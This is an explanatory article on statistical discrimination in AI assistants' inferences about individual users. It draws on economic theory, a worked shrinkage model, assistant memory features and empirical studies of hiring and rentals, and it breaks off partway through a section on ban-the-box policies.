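# Statistical Discrimination in AI Inferences About Individual Users

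## What is statistical discrimination, and where does it arise in AI systems?

Statistical discrimination means treating individuals differently because of beliefs about what their group is like on average. Economists developed the idea in the early 1970s to explain why employers with no hostility toward a group might still treat its members worse in hiring and pay. The idea now also applies to AI assistants, many of which adapt their answers to the user. They often have little information about that user, so they may rely on what is typical of similar people.

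Nell, a hypothetical user, has had two conversations with an assistant. In one, she asked how to adjust a knitting pattern for a thinner yarn. In the other, she pasted in an error message from a Python program and asked what had caused it. Afterwards, the system writes a note about her: "The user is a woman who knits and writes some Python. She wants simple explanations." This note is a user profile, a short description that a system makes from past interactions and consults later.

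Very little of it came from Nell. She told the assistant that she had a pattern, a thinner yarn and an error. She never mentioned her sex, her programming experience or how she likes things explained. Her behaviour also suggests that she probably knits (though she might have been helping a relative) and has some Python code that fails. The other two entries, "a woman" and "wants simple explanations", can't be inferred from the conversations alone.

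The guess "a woman" relies on a base rate, which is how common a trait or preference is in a group before one knows anything about the individual. If most people who ask about knitting are women, a model trained on a great deal of human writing will tend to guess that the user is a woman. "Wants simple explanations" then assumes that a woman would like things kept simple, based on some belief about women or about women who program. Nothing Nell did is evidence for this, so it is a group-based inference, meaning a conclusion about one user that rests on a believed group average rather than on evidence about that user.

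Suppose Nell is a woman who has written Python for a living for ten years. The profile then has her sex right but probably has her preference wrong. Plenty of experienced programmers do want the short version, though, and Nell might be one of them. The entry about her preference would then be true, but nothing she said or did would support it.

Evidence about a person can be hard to separate from a group average, because even "she probably knits" relies on the generalisation that people who ask about knitting patterns tend to knit. A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine that the groups don't differ. If men and women liked simple explanations equally often, the entry about explanations would lose its only support, but the failing Python program would still be evidence about the user.

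### Belief and dislike

Economists usually illustrate statistical discrimination with an employer. In the US National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), the employer thinks that people with criminal records make unsatisfactory workers and that black applicants are more likely to have a record. The employer has no way to check, so judges a black applicant partly by the group average. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes the general case, in which a decision-maker uses easily observed characteristics as a stand-in for hidden ones that matter to the outcome. The observed characteristics are usually race, ethnicity or gender, but they can also be things people choose, such as a language or membership of a club. An assistant in a text conversation can't see the user's face, and much of what it has to go on, such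 as topics, phrasing and the language of the message, falls into this chosen category.

*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) says that economists define discrimination as a difference in treatment between otherwise identical individuals from different social groups. An inference about a user therefore becomes discrimination only when it affects how the system treats that user. For example, an assistant might receive the same messages from two users but take one to be a woman and the other a man. If it then gives her the beginner's explanation of the Python error and him the full one, the group-based inference has led to statistical discrimination.

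Shortage of information is what makes the practice tempting. The National Research Council points to the one-page résumé and the brief interview, and adds that decision-makers discount what applicants claim about themselves, since a lazy applicant can promise hard work as easily as a diligent one. The parallel with assistants holds only partly. At cold start, the stage at which a system has little or no data about a new user, an assistant is as short of facts as any employer. But Nell has no motive to lie about how much detail she wants. The assistant could ask her and, for the most part, rely on the answer. (Age is an awkward exception, because a fifteen-year-old may have good reason to claim to be eighteen.)

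When nobody asks, a person who doesn't fit the average has to correct the assumption themselves. The council's examples are non-white business people who wear expensive suits to signal that they belong, and non-white parents who pay for private schools to signal a middle-class background. The equivalent for Nell would be to start every programming question by mentioning her ten years in the job.

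Gary Becker's older economic account of discrimination, from the 1950s, starts from dislike. In his model, people have a "taste for discrimination", an aversion to dealing with members of some group that affects their choices even when this leaves them worse off. *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, his Nobel lecture (Becker, 1992), mentions employees who refuse to work under a woman even when the job pays well. Better information does not sway such people, who may already know that she is a good manager. By contrast, someone who discriminates on statistical grounds alone should stop once they have enough facts about the individual.

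The statistical account explains Nell's profile better than dislike does, since the system has no apparent stake in avoiding her. The account fits if "belief" is read loosely to include an association that a model picked up in training, even if no one ever stated or endorsed it. Dislike can still enter indirectly, because language models learn from people's writing, some of which is hostile. The council holds that when a belief about a group grew out of prejudice, discriminating on the basis of that belief is indistinguishable from the prejudice itself.

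Beliefs about groups can also be wrong. Many economists have reserved the term statistical discrimination for cases where the beliefs are correct. The National Research Council does the same, while noting that the practice is illegal in hiring even when the averages are right. Bohren and colleagues think this definition is too narrow, and they call discrimination based on mistaken beliefs inaccurate statistical discrimination. Some mistaken beliefs come from mental shortcuts that produce systematically false stereotypes. Others come from missing information, which can mislead even a rational person. Their example is an employer who knows the correct averages for two groups but does not know that the job applicants from one group are unusually able members of it.

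It would be easy to make the same mistake about Nell. Suppose women as a whole did have less programming experience than men. Women who paste Python errors into an assistant might still have as much as the men who do, because people with a broken Python program to fix are not typical of either sex. An average can be accurate for the general population and wrong for the people using the assistant. For AI systems, the broader usage of the term, which covers both true and false beliefs, is more practical because the averages a model relies on are spread across its internal numbers, and nobody can simply look them up and compare them with the facts.

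A belief about a group can also be accurate because it helped produce the difference it describes. Fang and Moro point out that the two founding papers, though often cited together, make different arguments. Edmund Phelps (1972) took a difference between groups as given and asked how an employer with imperfect information would respond. Kenneth Arrow (1973) showed how a belief could produce the difference. If employers expect few skilled workers in a group, its members gain less by acquiring skills, so fewer of them do, and the employers' expectation becomes accurate. Something similar is conceivable with AI assistants. A system that gives women simple answers will collect a long record of women receiving them without complaint, and a later system could learn from that record that women want simple answers.

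### Three ways in

A group average can affect the answers Nell gets whether she stated a group label, the system guessed one, or no label was involved. A safeguard against one of these cases may not work against another.

The simplest case is a label the user has stated. Nell might have written "as a woman getting back into coding", or filled in a gender field when she opened her account. Meta, for instance, tells users of its assistant, Meta AI, that it will use profile information such as their age and gender to help personalize their interactions with AI. The system doesn't have to guess Nell's gender, but it relies on a group average when it infers from "woman" a preference she never expressed. Some uses of a label involve no such inference. In a language whose adjectives change with gender, an assistant needs to know Nell's gender to address her correctly.

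Often the user gives no label, and the system infers one from cues. Researchers call it implicit personalization when cues about who the user is change a model's answers without the user asking it to adapt. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) opens with an example that is nearly the reverse of Nell's. A man talks about hobbies such as clothing design with Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, and the model treats him as a woman. First names and dialect features can also be cues.

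Some companies build such guesses in on purpose. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, from January 2026, describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. It uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and patterns of use over time. The purpose is protective, and a teenager's word about their age is weak evidence, so there is a real case for looking at behaviour. Still, an adult who is active at the same hours as a typical teenager could be given restrictions meant for minors. Guessing a label can lead to two kinds of error, because the system may put the user in the wrong group, and the group's average may not fit the user anyway.

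An average can also shape the answer when the system never represents a label. It does so through a proxy, a feature such as a topic or a writing style that correlates with group membership and can stand in for it. (Economists tend to use "proxy" for group membership itself, as a stand-in for a hidden trait.) Suppose the company behind Nell's assistant has a preference model, which predicts which of several responses a user would prefer. Developers call it a reward model when they use its score in training. Suppose also that the people whose choices it learned from included many women who knit and who chose the plainer answers. The model may then score plain answers higher whenever a user's history mentions knitting, and Nell gets a plain answer about Python. No part of this process needs to represent "woman", so deleting the gender field from her account would change nothing, and someone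 who searched her profile for demographic words would find no sign of the problem.

Whether that is discrimination against women or just an average about knitters depends partly on facts that an outsider may not have. If men who knit chose plain answers just as often as women who knit, the average describes knitters in general, and the system misjudged Nell because she knits. The effect on women could still be much the same if most knitters are women. The National Research Council's definition of racial discrimination covers both possibilities. It includes different treatment on the basis of race, and also treatment on other, inadequately justified grounds that leaves a racial group worse off.

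### What assistants keep about their users

Systems that write and store notes like Nell's are now ordinary products. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes a background process in which ChatGPT reviews past chats and composes memories without waiting for the user to ask. Users can read and correct a summary of these memories, but OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the system can draw on more than the summary. It also says ChatGPT may use the name on the account when it is relevant, and a name is a cue to sex and often to ethnicity.

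Microsoft 365 Copilot automatically saves key details from conversations and, Microsoft said in February 2026, can infer from earlier chats what matters to the user. Meta AI also saves some details automatically. Google's Gemini has an optional equivalent. Google's *Personal Intelligence* lets Gemini draw on past chats and on connected services such as Gmail, Photos and YouTube, though Google has not offered it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

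Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has memory on by default for individual plans and saves it as a set of topics during the conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that Claude does not store sensitive matters such as health, race, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity unless the user opts in. That rule would probably keep "is a woman" out of Nell's profile. But it might not keep out "wants simple explanations", even if a model inferred that from her gender, because Claude saves communication preferences.

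Many errors in these features have nothing to do with group averages. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) lists known faults in Google's system, including a trip to Australia planned around coffee shops because the user likes them, and concert suggestions for a user mistaken for a heavy metal fan after buying tickets for a brother's birthday. The first error stretches real evidence about the user too far, and the second attributes someone else's taste to the user. Neither requires a belief about what people of the user's sex, age or background tend to like.

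A stored guess can also outlast the conversation it came from, since OpenAI and Anthropic both tell users that deleting a chat may not delete the memories drawn from it. Nell could delete both of her conversations and still have an assistant that keeps its explanations simple, long after cold start, when she has given it far better evidence of what she wants.

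## How much should an estimate of one person rely on the group average?

A group average is most useful when a system has almost no other information about a person, and it should count for less as evidence about that person builds up. Given some assumptions, how much less can be calculated. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) brought that calculation into the economics of discrimination. The paper opens with a traveller in a strange town who always eats outside the hotel without first trying its restaurant. The hotel would sometimes have served the better dinner, but the rule still makes sense if finding out about restaurants takes enough effort and the traveller believes the hotel's is worse at least half the time.

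Phelps then considers an employer who has an applicant's test score and can also see their skin colour or sex. In *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, Aigner and Cain (1977) simplify the model and dispute Phelps's view of what counts as discrimination. Their version works for any trait that a decision-maker can measure only imperfectly, including what a user wants from an assistant.

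### Combining the signal with the average

Suppose Nell's assistant estimates how much technical detail each user wants, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its users fall into two groups of equal size. One group wants 60 on average and the other 40, and the standard deviation (SD, roughly the typical distance from the average) within each group is 15. Nell is in the group with the lower average, but she has ten years of Python experience and wants 70. These numbers are invented.

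The assistant can't see the 70. Each interaction gives it a signal, such as whether she uses technical terms or asks a follow-up question, which it converts to the same scale. The signal equals her true value plus noise. People write differently when they are in a hurry, or on a phone, or passing on a colleague's question, so the noise is large, with an SD of 30. The model combines the signal with the group mean:

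estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × group mean

w = trait variance within the group / (trait variance within the group + noise variance)

Variance is the SD squared, so the trait variance is 225, the noise variance is 900, and w = 225 / (225 + 900) = 0.2. With the same signal of 70, the estimate is 62 for a user in the higher group (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 60) and 46 for a user in the lower group (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40), a difference of 16 points.

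Statisticians call this shrinkage, which means moving an estimate of an individual towards an average because the individual evidence is noisy. The weight on that evidence, w, is what test theory calls the reliability of a test. It rises as the evidence gets less noisy and as members of the group vary more. The gap between the two groups affects where the estimate moves to, but it doesn't affect w, which determines what fraction of the distance the estimate moves.

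More evidence raises w. If the noise is independent across interactions, the average of sixteen signals has a sixteenth of the noise variance of a single signal, about 56, and w rises to 0.8. When those sixteen signals average 70, the estimates are 68 for a user in the higher group and 64 for one in the lower group, so the gap falls from 16 points to 4.

The formula gives the smallest average squared error, and a little algebra shows why. The estimate can go wrong in two ways. It takes in w times the noise, and it also moves a fraction (1 − w) of the distance from the user's true value to the group mean. When these two errors are unrelated, the average squared error after one interaction is

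w² × 900 + (1 − w)² × 225.

Relying on the signal alone (w = 1) gives 900, relying on the group mean alone (w = 0) gives 225, and an even split (w = 0.5) gives 281. The minimum is 180, at w = 0.2. If both the trait and the noise are normally distributed, no method does better on this measure. For other distributions, the formula is still the best straight-line rule.

The group mean alone is much more accurate than the signal alone because, with an SD of 30, an assistant can learn very little about anyone from one interaction. An assistant that took every first message at face value would do much worse than one that ignored first messages altogether.

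### Who gains and who loses

The assistant could also ignore the group. Phelps begins with an employer who has no group information and mentions that the Boston Symphony Orchestra auditioned players behind an opaque screen. Without group information, the assistant would shrink its estimates towards the overall mean of 50. The trait variance among all users is 325, because the difference between the group means adds 100 to the 225 within each group. Replacing 225 with 325 in the same formula gives the best linear estimate that ignores the group.

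| | One interaction | Sixteen interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the signal, using the group | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Weight on the signal, ignoring the group | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Average squared error, using the group | 180 | 45 |
| Average squared error, ignoring the group | 239 | 48 |
| Average shortfall in Nell's estimate, using the group | 24 | 6 |
| Average shortfall in Nell's estimate, ignoring the group | 15 | 3 |

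Group data cut the average squared error by about a quarter after one interaction but by only 6 percent after sixteen. In this example, knowing the group helps about as much as 1.2 extra interactions, however many the assistant has already had. An assistant could gain as much from two more exchanges with the user, or from one direct question if the answer were less noisy than an ordinary message.

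Group data makes estimates more accurate on average, but it makes Nell's less accurate. After one interaction, the estimate for her falls an average of 24 points short with group data and 15 points short without it. For a user in the higher group who also wants 70, the estimate falls only 8 points short with group data, which is closer than it would be without it.

Nell is unusual, since only about one in 44 members of her group wants 70 or more, but group data can also make estimates worse for people who are less unusual. After one interaction, using group data increases the expected squared error for everyone in the lower group who wants more than about 47, which is roughly a third of the group, and for the third of the higher group who want less than about 53. It reduces the expected error for the remaining two-thirds of each group by enough to lower the overall average error.

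Some shrinkage still makes Nell's estimate more accurate. If the assistant took her first signal at face value, the estimate would be right on average but would vary so widely that its average squared error would be 900. Shrinking the estimate towards 50, without group data, lowers that error to 279. Using group data moves the target to 40 and lowers the error only to 612, which is about half the improvement.

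Leaving out the label doesn't always keep the group average out of an assistant's estimate. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) considers a decision-maker who receives a score that is already a prediction of ability. In that model, the best estimate is the score itself, whether or not the decision-maker sees the group, and able members of the group with the lower mean can remain at a disadvantage. The score an assistant calculates from Nell's messages may be this kind of prediction if a proxy such as knitting has already lowered it.

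### Is that discrimination?

Aigner and Cain show that, at every level of ability, someone from the group with the lower mean receives a lower estimate, on average, than an equally able person from the other group. Yet the estimates are accurate on average for people in the same group who share a signal. Among users in Nell's group who send a signal of 70, the average true value is 46, because most of them want something close to the group mean and looked more technical than usual that day. If the assistant gave everyone with that signal the group-blind estimate of 55, it would overshoot by 9 points on average in the lower group and undershoot by 7 in the higher one.

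So equal treatment for equal signals conflicts with equal accuracy for the two groups, and more careful calculation won't remove the conflict. Phelps counted different treatment of people with the same test score as discrimination, but Aigner and Cain did not. In their view, an employer who pays workers what their scores and group predict is paying each group in line with its average productivity, and equal pay for equal scores would underpay the more productive group. They blamed the schooling and other earlier disadvantages that make the averages differ. They still found the inequality between equally able workers "profoundly disturbing", but took some comfort that it shrinks as employers learn more.

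*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) labels the two positions by the level at which discrimination occurs. It occurs at the individual level when two people with the same signal receive different estimates, and at the group level when two groups with the same distribution of the trait receive different treatment on average. Nell's case is discrimination at the individual level. Whether it wrongs her is a moral question that the formula can't settle, and Phelps didn't think it did: "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical."

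### Protecting the exceptional

The same trade-off appears in baseball. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, uses the batting averages of 18 players after their first 45 turns at bat in 1970 to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Moving each player's early average towards the average of all 18 reduced the total squared error to 28 percent of the error from using the early averages alone. The method predicted .294 for Roberto Clemente, who had started at .400 and hit .346 over the remaining games.

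The chapter also reports a simulation with ten cases, nine fairly close together and one far away. Shrinkage lowered the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13, but the distant case's error nearly doubled, from 1.08 to 2.04. One compromise is to cap how far an estimate may move from the person's own figure. One such cap gives Clemente an estimate of .334 and loses only about a tenth of the overall gain in accuracy.

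Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, argue that the problem arises because the standard formula moves every estimate the same proportion of the way to the mean. They replace the normal distribution of ability with heavier-tailed ones, under which exceptional people are less improbable. Estimates near the middle hardly change, while estimates far from it stay closer to the individual's own record. This raised the prediction for Clemente from .290, under their version of the standard method, to as much as .314.

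Neither remedy would help Nell much at first, because the assistant needs enough evidence to recognise her as an exception. With this much noise, a signal of 70 isn't unusual for a member of the lower group, so the assistant can't tell an exceptional user from an ordinary one whose signal is high by chance.

Another way to help her is to shrink her estimate towards the average of people more like her. The textbook chapter describes shrinkage as learning from the experience of others, and raises the question "Which others?" Clemente's estimate moved towards the mean of less talented players. The mean for people who have written Python for ten years might be close to 70, and shrinking Nell's estimate towards that would do her little harm. But the assistant has to know about her ten years of experience, and the mean of a narrower group is less reliable because it is calculated from fewer people.

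### When one group is harder to read

In the second form of the theory, the groups have the same average but one group's signals are noisier. Phelps mentions this only briefly, as a "further case" in which employers regard white applicants' test scores as more reliable than black applicants'. Aigner and Cain thought it fit the facts better than Phelps's main assumptions, and cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less well for black students than for white ones. Fang and Moro mention language barriers between employers and minority workers as another possible source of the extra noise.

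For an assistant, the noisier group might be people who write in a dialect that is rare in its training data, or who ask about topics it handles badly. Suppose dialect speakers and other users now both want 50 on average, again with an SD of 15, but the noise has an SD of 45 for dialect speakers and 30 for other users. After sixteen interactions, w is 0.64 for dialect speakers and 0.8 for other users. An average signal of 70 produces an estimate of about 63 for a dialect speaker and 66 for another user. An average signal of 30 produces estimates of about 37 and 34. The assistant treats dialect speakers as more alike than they are, even though it assumes that both groups want the same level of detail on average.

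In a labour market, strong workers in the noisier group earn too little and weak ones too much, but these errors offset each other and the group's average pay is the same. For that reason, Aigner and Cain refused to call this version economic discrimination either. Their argument doesn't carry over well to an assistant. An unskilled worker may welcome an employer's overestimate, but a user who wants a short answer doesn't benefit from a long one. Errors in both directions make the assistant less useful, and they are larger on average for the noisier group, whose average squared error after 16 interactions is 81, against 45 for the other group. A dialect speaker would need 36 interactions to get the accuracy that other users get after 16.

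Equal averages can also hide unequal treatment when the assistant makes a yes-or-no choice. For example, it might offer an expert mode to anyone whose estimate exceeds 65, a level of detail that about 16 percent of each group actually want. After one interaction, it would make the offer to about 1.3 percent of the users it reads well and to less than 0.1 percent of dialect speakers, because their estimates stay close to the mean. After sixteen interactions, the shares are 13 and 11 percent. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) reports more generally that a group with noisier signals is underrepresented whenever a rational decision-maker selects fewer than half of the candidates. In the extreme case, a model by Cornell and Welch that Fang and Moro describe, the probability that every job goes to the group with better signals approaches 1 as the number of candidates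 per job grows.

Aigner and Cain proposed risk aversion as an explanation for unequal average pay. An employer who dislikes uncertainty will pay less for a worker whose score is less reliable, even when the expected productivity is the same. They doubted that this could account for much of the actual wage gap, partly because large firms can absorb such risks. Risk aversion might matter more when developers design an assistant. A developer who thinks that confusing a beginner is worse than boring an expert would lower uncertain estimates of users' expertise, so the assistant would give simpler answers to the people whose expertise it estimates least reliably.

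Signals about two groups can differ in which types of people they distinguish, as well as in how noisy they are. *A characterization of “Phelpsian” statistical discrimination* (Chambers and Echenique, 2018) gives an example in which two populations each contain the same three types of worker in equal shares. The employer can pick out type one in the first population but can't separate types two and three. In the second, it can pick out type three but can't separate types one and two. Given the tasks available, the average worker brings in 3/2 in the first population and 4/3 in the second. Neither set of signals is better for every purpose, but the first suits this employer's tasks better. Similarly, an assistant might easily tell which speakers of a dialect want examples but struggle to tell which want detail, even though the right length for an answer depends on how much detail they want.

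### When the inputs are wrong

Wrong group averages can make the formula's estimates less accurate than ones that ignore the group. Suppose the lower group's true mean is 50, but the assistant still uses 40. Its estimates for that group are then too low by an average of 8 points after one interaction and 2 points after sixteen. After one interaction, the average squared error across both groups is 212, compared with about 196 for an assistant that ignores the group and uses the correct overall mean. Group data make the predictions worse here, even though the groups differ by 10 points, because the assistant assumes the difference is twice that large.

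People's beliefs about groups are often wrong, and *Base Rate Neglect as a Source of Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* shows that even true information about top performers can mislead people about the smaller group. Aigner and Cain set such mistakes aside, arguing that competition would drive out employers who kept making them. But competition may be slow to correct an assistant, because few users can compare the answer they got with the one a different estimate would have produced.

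Whether underestimating or overestimating the noise does more harm depends on how many interactions the assistant has had. An assistant that takes the noise SD to be 10 when it is really 30 gives its first signal far too much weight, and its average squared error is 453, about twice what it would get by ignoring the signal. An assistant that takes the noise SD to be 60 starts with an error of 202, close to the minimum of 180. After sixteen interactions, however, the first assistant's error is 53 and the second's is 70, because the second still gives the group mean too much weight despite having good evidence about the person. Underestimating how much people within a group differ has the same effect as overestimating the noise. The note in Nell's profile, "She wants simple explanations", is the limiting case. If later answers follow the note and nothing Nell does can revise it, w stays at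 zero.

The noise also has to average out to zero. If a dialect makes its speakers look 10 points less technical than they are, Aigner and Cain's solution is to add the 10 points back, which works if the developer knows about the distortion. Otherwise the error grows as evidence comes in, whereas the error from a wrong group mean shrinks. The estimate is 2 points too low after one interaction and 8 points too low after sixteen, because w rises and the assistant gives more weight to the distorted signal.

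Independence is probably the hardest condition to meet. Sixteen conversations on the same phone, or about the same failing program, aren't sixteen separate pieces of evidence. If the errors in any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, the right weight on their average is 0.32. An assistant that uses 0.8 has an average squared error of about 315, worse than if it used the group mean alone.

Finally, the system has to apply the formula consistently. *When Less Is More* finds that even slight inconsistency can make predictions less accurate with group membership than without it. In the example, random variation in the group adjustment with an SD of about 8 points would cancel the whole benefit of group data after one interaction. After sixteen interactions, an SD of 2 would more than cancel it. Pett, in *Discrimination Isn't Just Unethical, It's Inefficient*, a summary of the same research,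 suggests that AI could remove the human inconsistency, though biased data would remain a problem. That seems right for a program that calculates w explicitly, but a language model that writes a guess into a profile may never calculate w, and could easily give the group average more weight in one conversation than in the next.

The model also assumes that signals keep arriving whatever the assistant does. Onuchic describes work by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which an employer learns about workers only by giving them tasks. When the news is mostly good, as with a scientist's discoveries, a small initial preference for one worker corrects itself. When the news is mostly bad, as with a pilot's emergency landings, the preferred worker keeps the job as long as nothing goes wrong, and the employer may never learn anything about the other. An assistant that takes Nell's silence about simple answers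 as approval is much like an employer who hears only bad news. It never sees how she would respond to a detailed answer, though it could find out by giving her one now and then.

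## What does evidence from hiring, housing and markets show?

The weighting formula gives good estimates only when the group averages are right and the decision-maker weighs individual evidence correctly. Economists have tested whether people who hire, rent and buy meet those conditions, and what they do when they no longer have a piece of information about the individual. Most people in these studies were judging someone they barely knew, much as an assistant does with a new user.

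### Are beliefs about groups accurate?

Bohren and colleagues argue that researchers can't use data on hiring and productivity alone to distinguish an employer who dislikes working with women from one who mistakenly thinks they are less productive, because both may turn down exactly the same applicants. Researchers often infer an employer's motive by comparing how the employer treats two groups with how well each group performs. If women and men do equally good work but women get lower offers, researchers attribute the difference to dislike because accurate beliefs can't explain it, but this reasoning fails if the employer's beliefs can be wrong.

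Hiring decisions can also fail to reveal that an employer's beliefs are mistaken. Suppose an employer exaggerates the difference between two groups but sets a lower hiring standard for the weaker group in entry-level jobs. The hiring decisions may look just like those of an employer with correct beliefs and no preference for either group. The mistake starts to matter at promotion, when the employer no longer lowers the standard. Bohren and colleagues reviewed economics papers on discrimination published in ten journals between 1990 and 2018. About 62 percent tried to distinguish discrimination based on dislike from statistical discrimination, but fewer than 7 percent allowed for mistaken beliefs.

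One solution is to ask decision-makers what they believe. Bohren and colleagues had 589 online workers in the United States and India answer 50 maths questions each. Another 577 people played employers. Each employer saw 20 workers' profiles, which listed gender, age, country and details such as a favourite film, and stated the most they would pay to hire each worker. A hired worker earned the employer one cent per correct answer, so offers in cents can be compared with scores. The employers then estimated each group's average score, learned the true averages and made offers to ten more workers.

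| Difference between groups | First offers (cents) | Actual scores | Believed scores | Offers after learning the averages (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men minus women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 | 1.69 |
| Indians minus Americans | 2.14 | −0.65 | 2.72 | 1.07 |

In the second row, Indian workers received higher offers despite scoring slightly lower, but the employers believed they had scored higher, by more than enough to explain the offers. In the first row, men scored 3 points higher but received offers only about 1 cent higher. The employers underestimated the difference in scores, which explains most of the shortfall in men's offers. Without the believed scores, these results would look like a preference for Indian workers and a dislike of men.

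Telling employers the true averages halved the gap in offers between Indians and Americans but seems to have widened the gap between men and women, so correcting a belief doesn't always make treatment more equal. The widening is only marginally significant, though, and some employers may have changed their offers to please the experimenters. Employers also offered tea drinkers half a cent more than coffee drinkers, so small gaps in these data may not mean much.

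The reasons for unequal treatment are just as hard to tell apart in software. Someone who sees only that an assistant gives women simpler answers can't tell whether it relies on a correct average, a false one, or training data from people who thought women ought to get simple answers. Asking an assistant what average it uses is less useful than asking an employer, because the average it states may not be the one that shapes its answers. Bohren and colleagues also propose varying the amount of individual evidence, for example by showing one customer review or five. A gap that comes from beliefs shrinks as evidence of the same kind accumulates, while one that comes from dislike remains. This is easier to test with software than with an employer, since a tester can rerun the same system with one message from a user or with twenty.

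### Do people use correct averages well?

People can misuse an average even when they know it exactly. Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2022) tested this in *Discrimination Without Reason*, using imaginary people from an orange group and a green group, whom participants had no reason to like or dislike. Each person had a value, shown as a number of black dots that flashed on a screen for a quarter of a second. Orange people averaged 60 dots and green people 40, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The 241 participants knew all this and made 75 estimates each, and greater accuracy gave them a better chance of winning $20. In the main version, they learned the person's colour just before they saw the dots.

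Participants made two mistakes that partly cancelled out. They gave their own impression of the dots a weight of 0.82, when the best weight for their eyesight was about 0.55. They also exaggerated the difference between the groups, with estimates about 2 points too low for green people and 1.5 points too high for orange ones. As a result, an orange person and a green person with the same number of dots received estimates about 7 points apart. Someone with the same eyesight who used the formula correctly would have put them about 9 points apart and been more accurate.

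Removing the exaggeration would have halved discrimination without making the estimates less accurate. Correcting the weight as well would have made the estimates about 25 percent more accurate but more than doubled the remaining discrimination. Better reasoning can therefore increase or reduce discrimination, depending on which mistake it corrects.

The mistakes persisted even though participants saw the right answer after every round. But when participants saw the dots before learning the colour, the exaggeration fell from 3.6 points to about 1.4, with no change in accuracy. When each participant judged only one of the groups, the exaggeration disappeared and accuracy improved. Esponda and colleagues conclude that contrasting two groups produces the bias, partly by distorting what people see.

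Trusting a quick glance too much is probably a human failing that a program wouldn't have if it calculated the weight explicitly. The exaggeration is harder to rule out in an assistant. An assistant serves every group, and if it reads "woman" at the top of a profile before it reads Nell's message, it gets the information in the order that led to worse results in this experiment. It is still unknown whether the order matters for a language model, and we can't tell from an experiment on people looking at dots.

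### Does evidence about a person displace the average?

In *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, Altonji and Pierret (2001) looked at the wages of 2,976 American men for signs that employers learn about workers' ability over time. Employers could see how long a man had spent at school, but generally not his score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which measures skills such as reading and arithmetic. The researchers could see both. If employers use schooling as a stand-in for ability, pay should follow schooling at first, then ability as employers learn more about each man.

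The comparison has to let the effects of schooling and the test score change at the same time. When employers are right about how much better educated workers are on average, later experience just confirms the average, and the overall link between schooling and pay needn't weaken. In these data it hardly moved. Once Altonji and Pierret allowed the effect of the test score to change as well, the expected pattern appeared:

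| Approximate difference in wages | On starting work | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One more year of schooling | 8.3 percent | 6.0 percent |
| A test score one SD higher | none | 6.9 percent |

The effect of the test score clearly rose, while the fall in the effect of schooling narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect of an older sibling's wage, which employers also don't normally know, rose too. A sibling's wage did not predict a man's starting wage, but after ten years a sibling wage 10 percent higher was associated with about 1.5 percent higher pay. Schooling still mattered after a decade, as expected if people learn useful things at school.

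Altonji and Pierret compared the wages of black and white men with the same schooling and test scores. They found no measurable gap at the start of the men's careers, though that estimate is imprecise, and a gap of roughly 13 percent after ten years. If employers had been using race as a stand-in for ability, the gap should have been there from the beginning. Altonji and Pierret conclude that statistical discrimination by race played a fairly small part in wages, but they urge caution because differences in training or other forms of discrimination could also make a gap grow. They also studied only wages, so their results don't capture employers' refusal to hire black applicants.

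Rental listings allow a cleaner test, because a flat changes less than a worker does and its number of reviews is public. Laouénan and Rathelot (2017), in *Ethnic Discrimination on an Online Marketplace of Vacation Rentals*, followed about 400,000 Airbnb listings in 19 North American and European cities for a year. They compared most hosts with two minority groups: those whose first names suggested Arab, Muslim or sub-Saharan African origins and, in North America, those who looked African-American in their photos. Minority hosts charged 16 percent less on average. Most of the difference came from the properties and their locations, but a 3.2 percent gap remained between comparable listings.

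That gap shrank as reviews accumulated, and among listings with more than 20 reviews it was no longer statistically significant. Prices also rose faster with each new review when the host belonged to a minority. This suggests that guests' beliefs, rather than dislike, explain the gap. In the published version, *Can Information Reduce Ethnic Discrimination?* (2022), Laouénan and Rathelot estimate that the whole gap would disappear if guests knew everything about a listing. They attribute three-quarters of it, or 2.5 percentage points, to guests' mistaken beliefs about the average quality of minority hosts' listings. The earlier version put that share at less than half, so the exact split is less certain than the finding that reviews close the gap.

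Reviews can help only after somebody has booked. Just over half of the listings gained a review during the study, and a minority host had to accept a lower price in the meantime. A user could be in a similar position when an assistant has no history with them. But reviews stay on a listing for every later guest to read, while what Nell teaches one assistant usually doesn't carry over to another company's product.

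Both studies suggest that evidence about an individual can replace a group average, but in each case someone kept looking at new evidence and acting on it. Employers watched people work, and competition gave them a reason to adjust pay. An assistant learns this way only if its developers have built it to revise a user's profile when the user's behaviour contradicts it.

### What happens when individual information is withheld?

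Many American states and cities have stopped employers from asking about criminal records on job application forms. Supporters call the policy "ban the box", after the box that applicants with a record had to tick. It aims to help people with records and to reduce racial inequality, since black men are more likely to have one. But an employer who can no longer see whether an applicant has a record may guess from the applicant's race.

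For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent employers in New Jersey and New York City about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men, before and after both places barred questions about criminal records on job applications in 2015. Some of the men had criminal records, and their names suggested that they were either black or white. According to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, employers who asked about criminal records called back 8.2 percent of applicants with a record and 13.4 percent of those without one.

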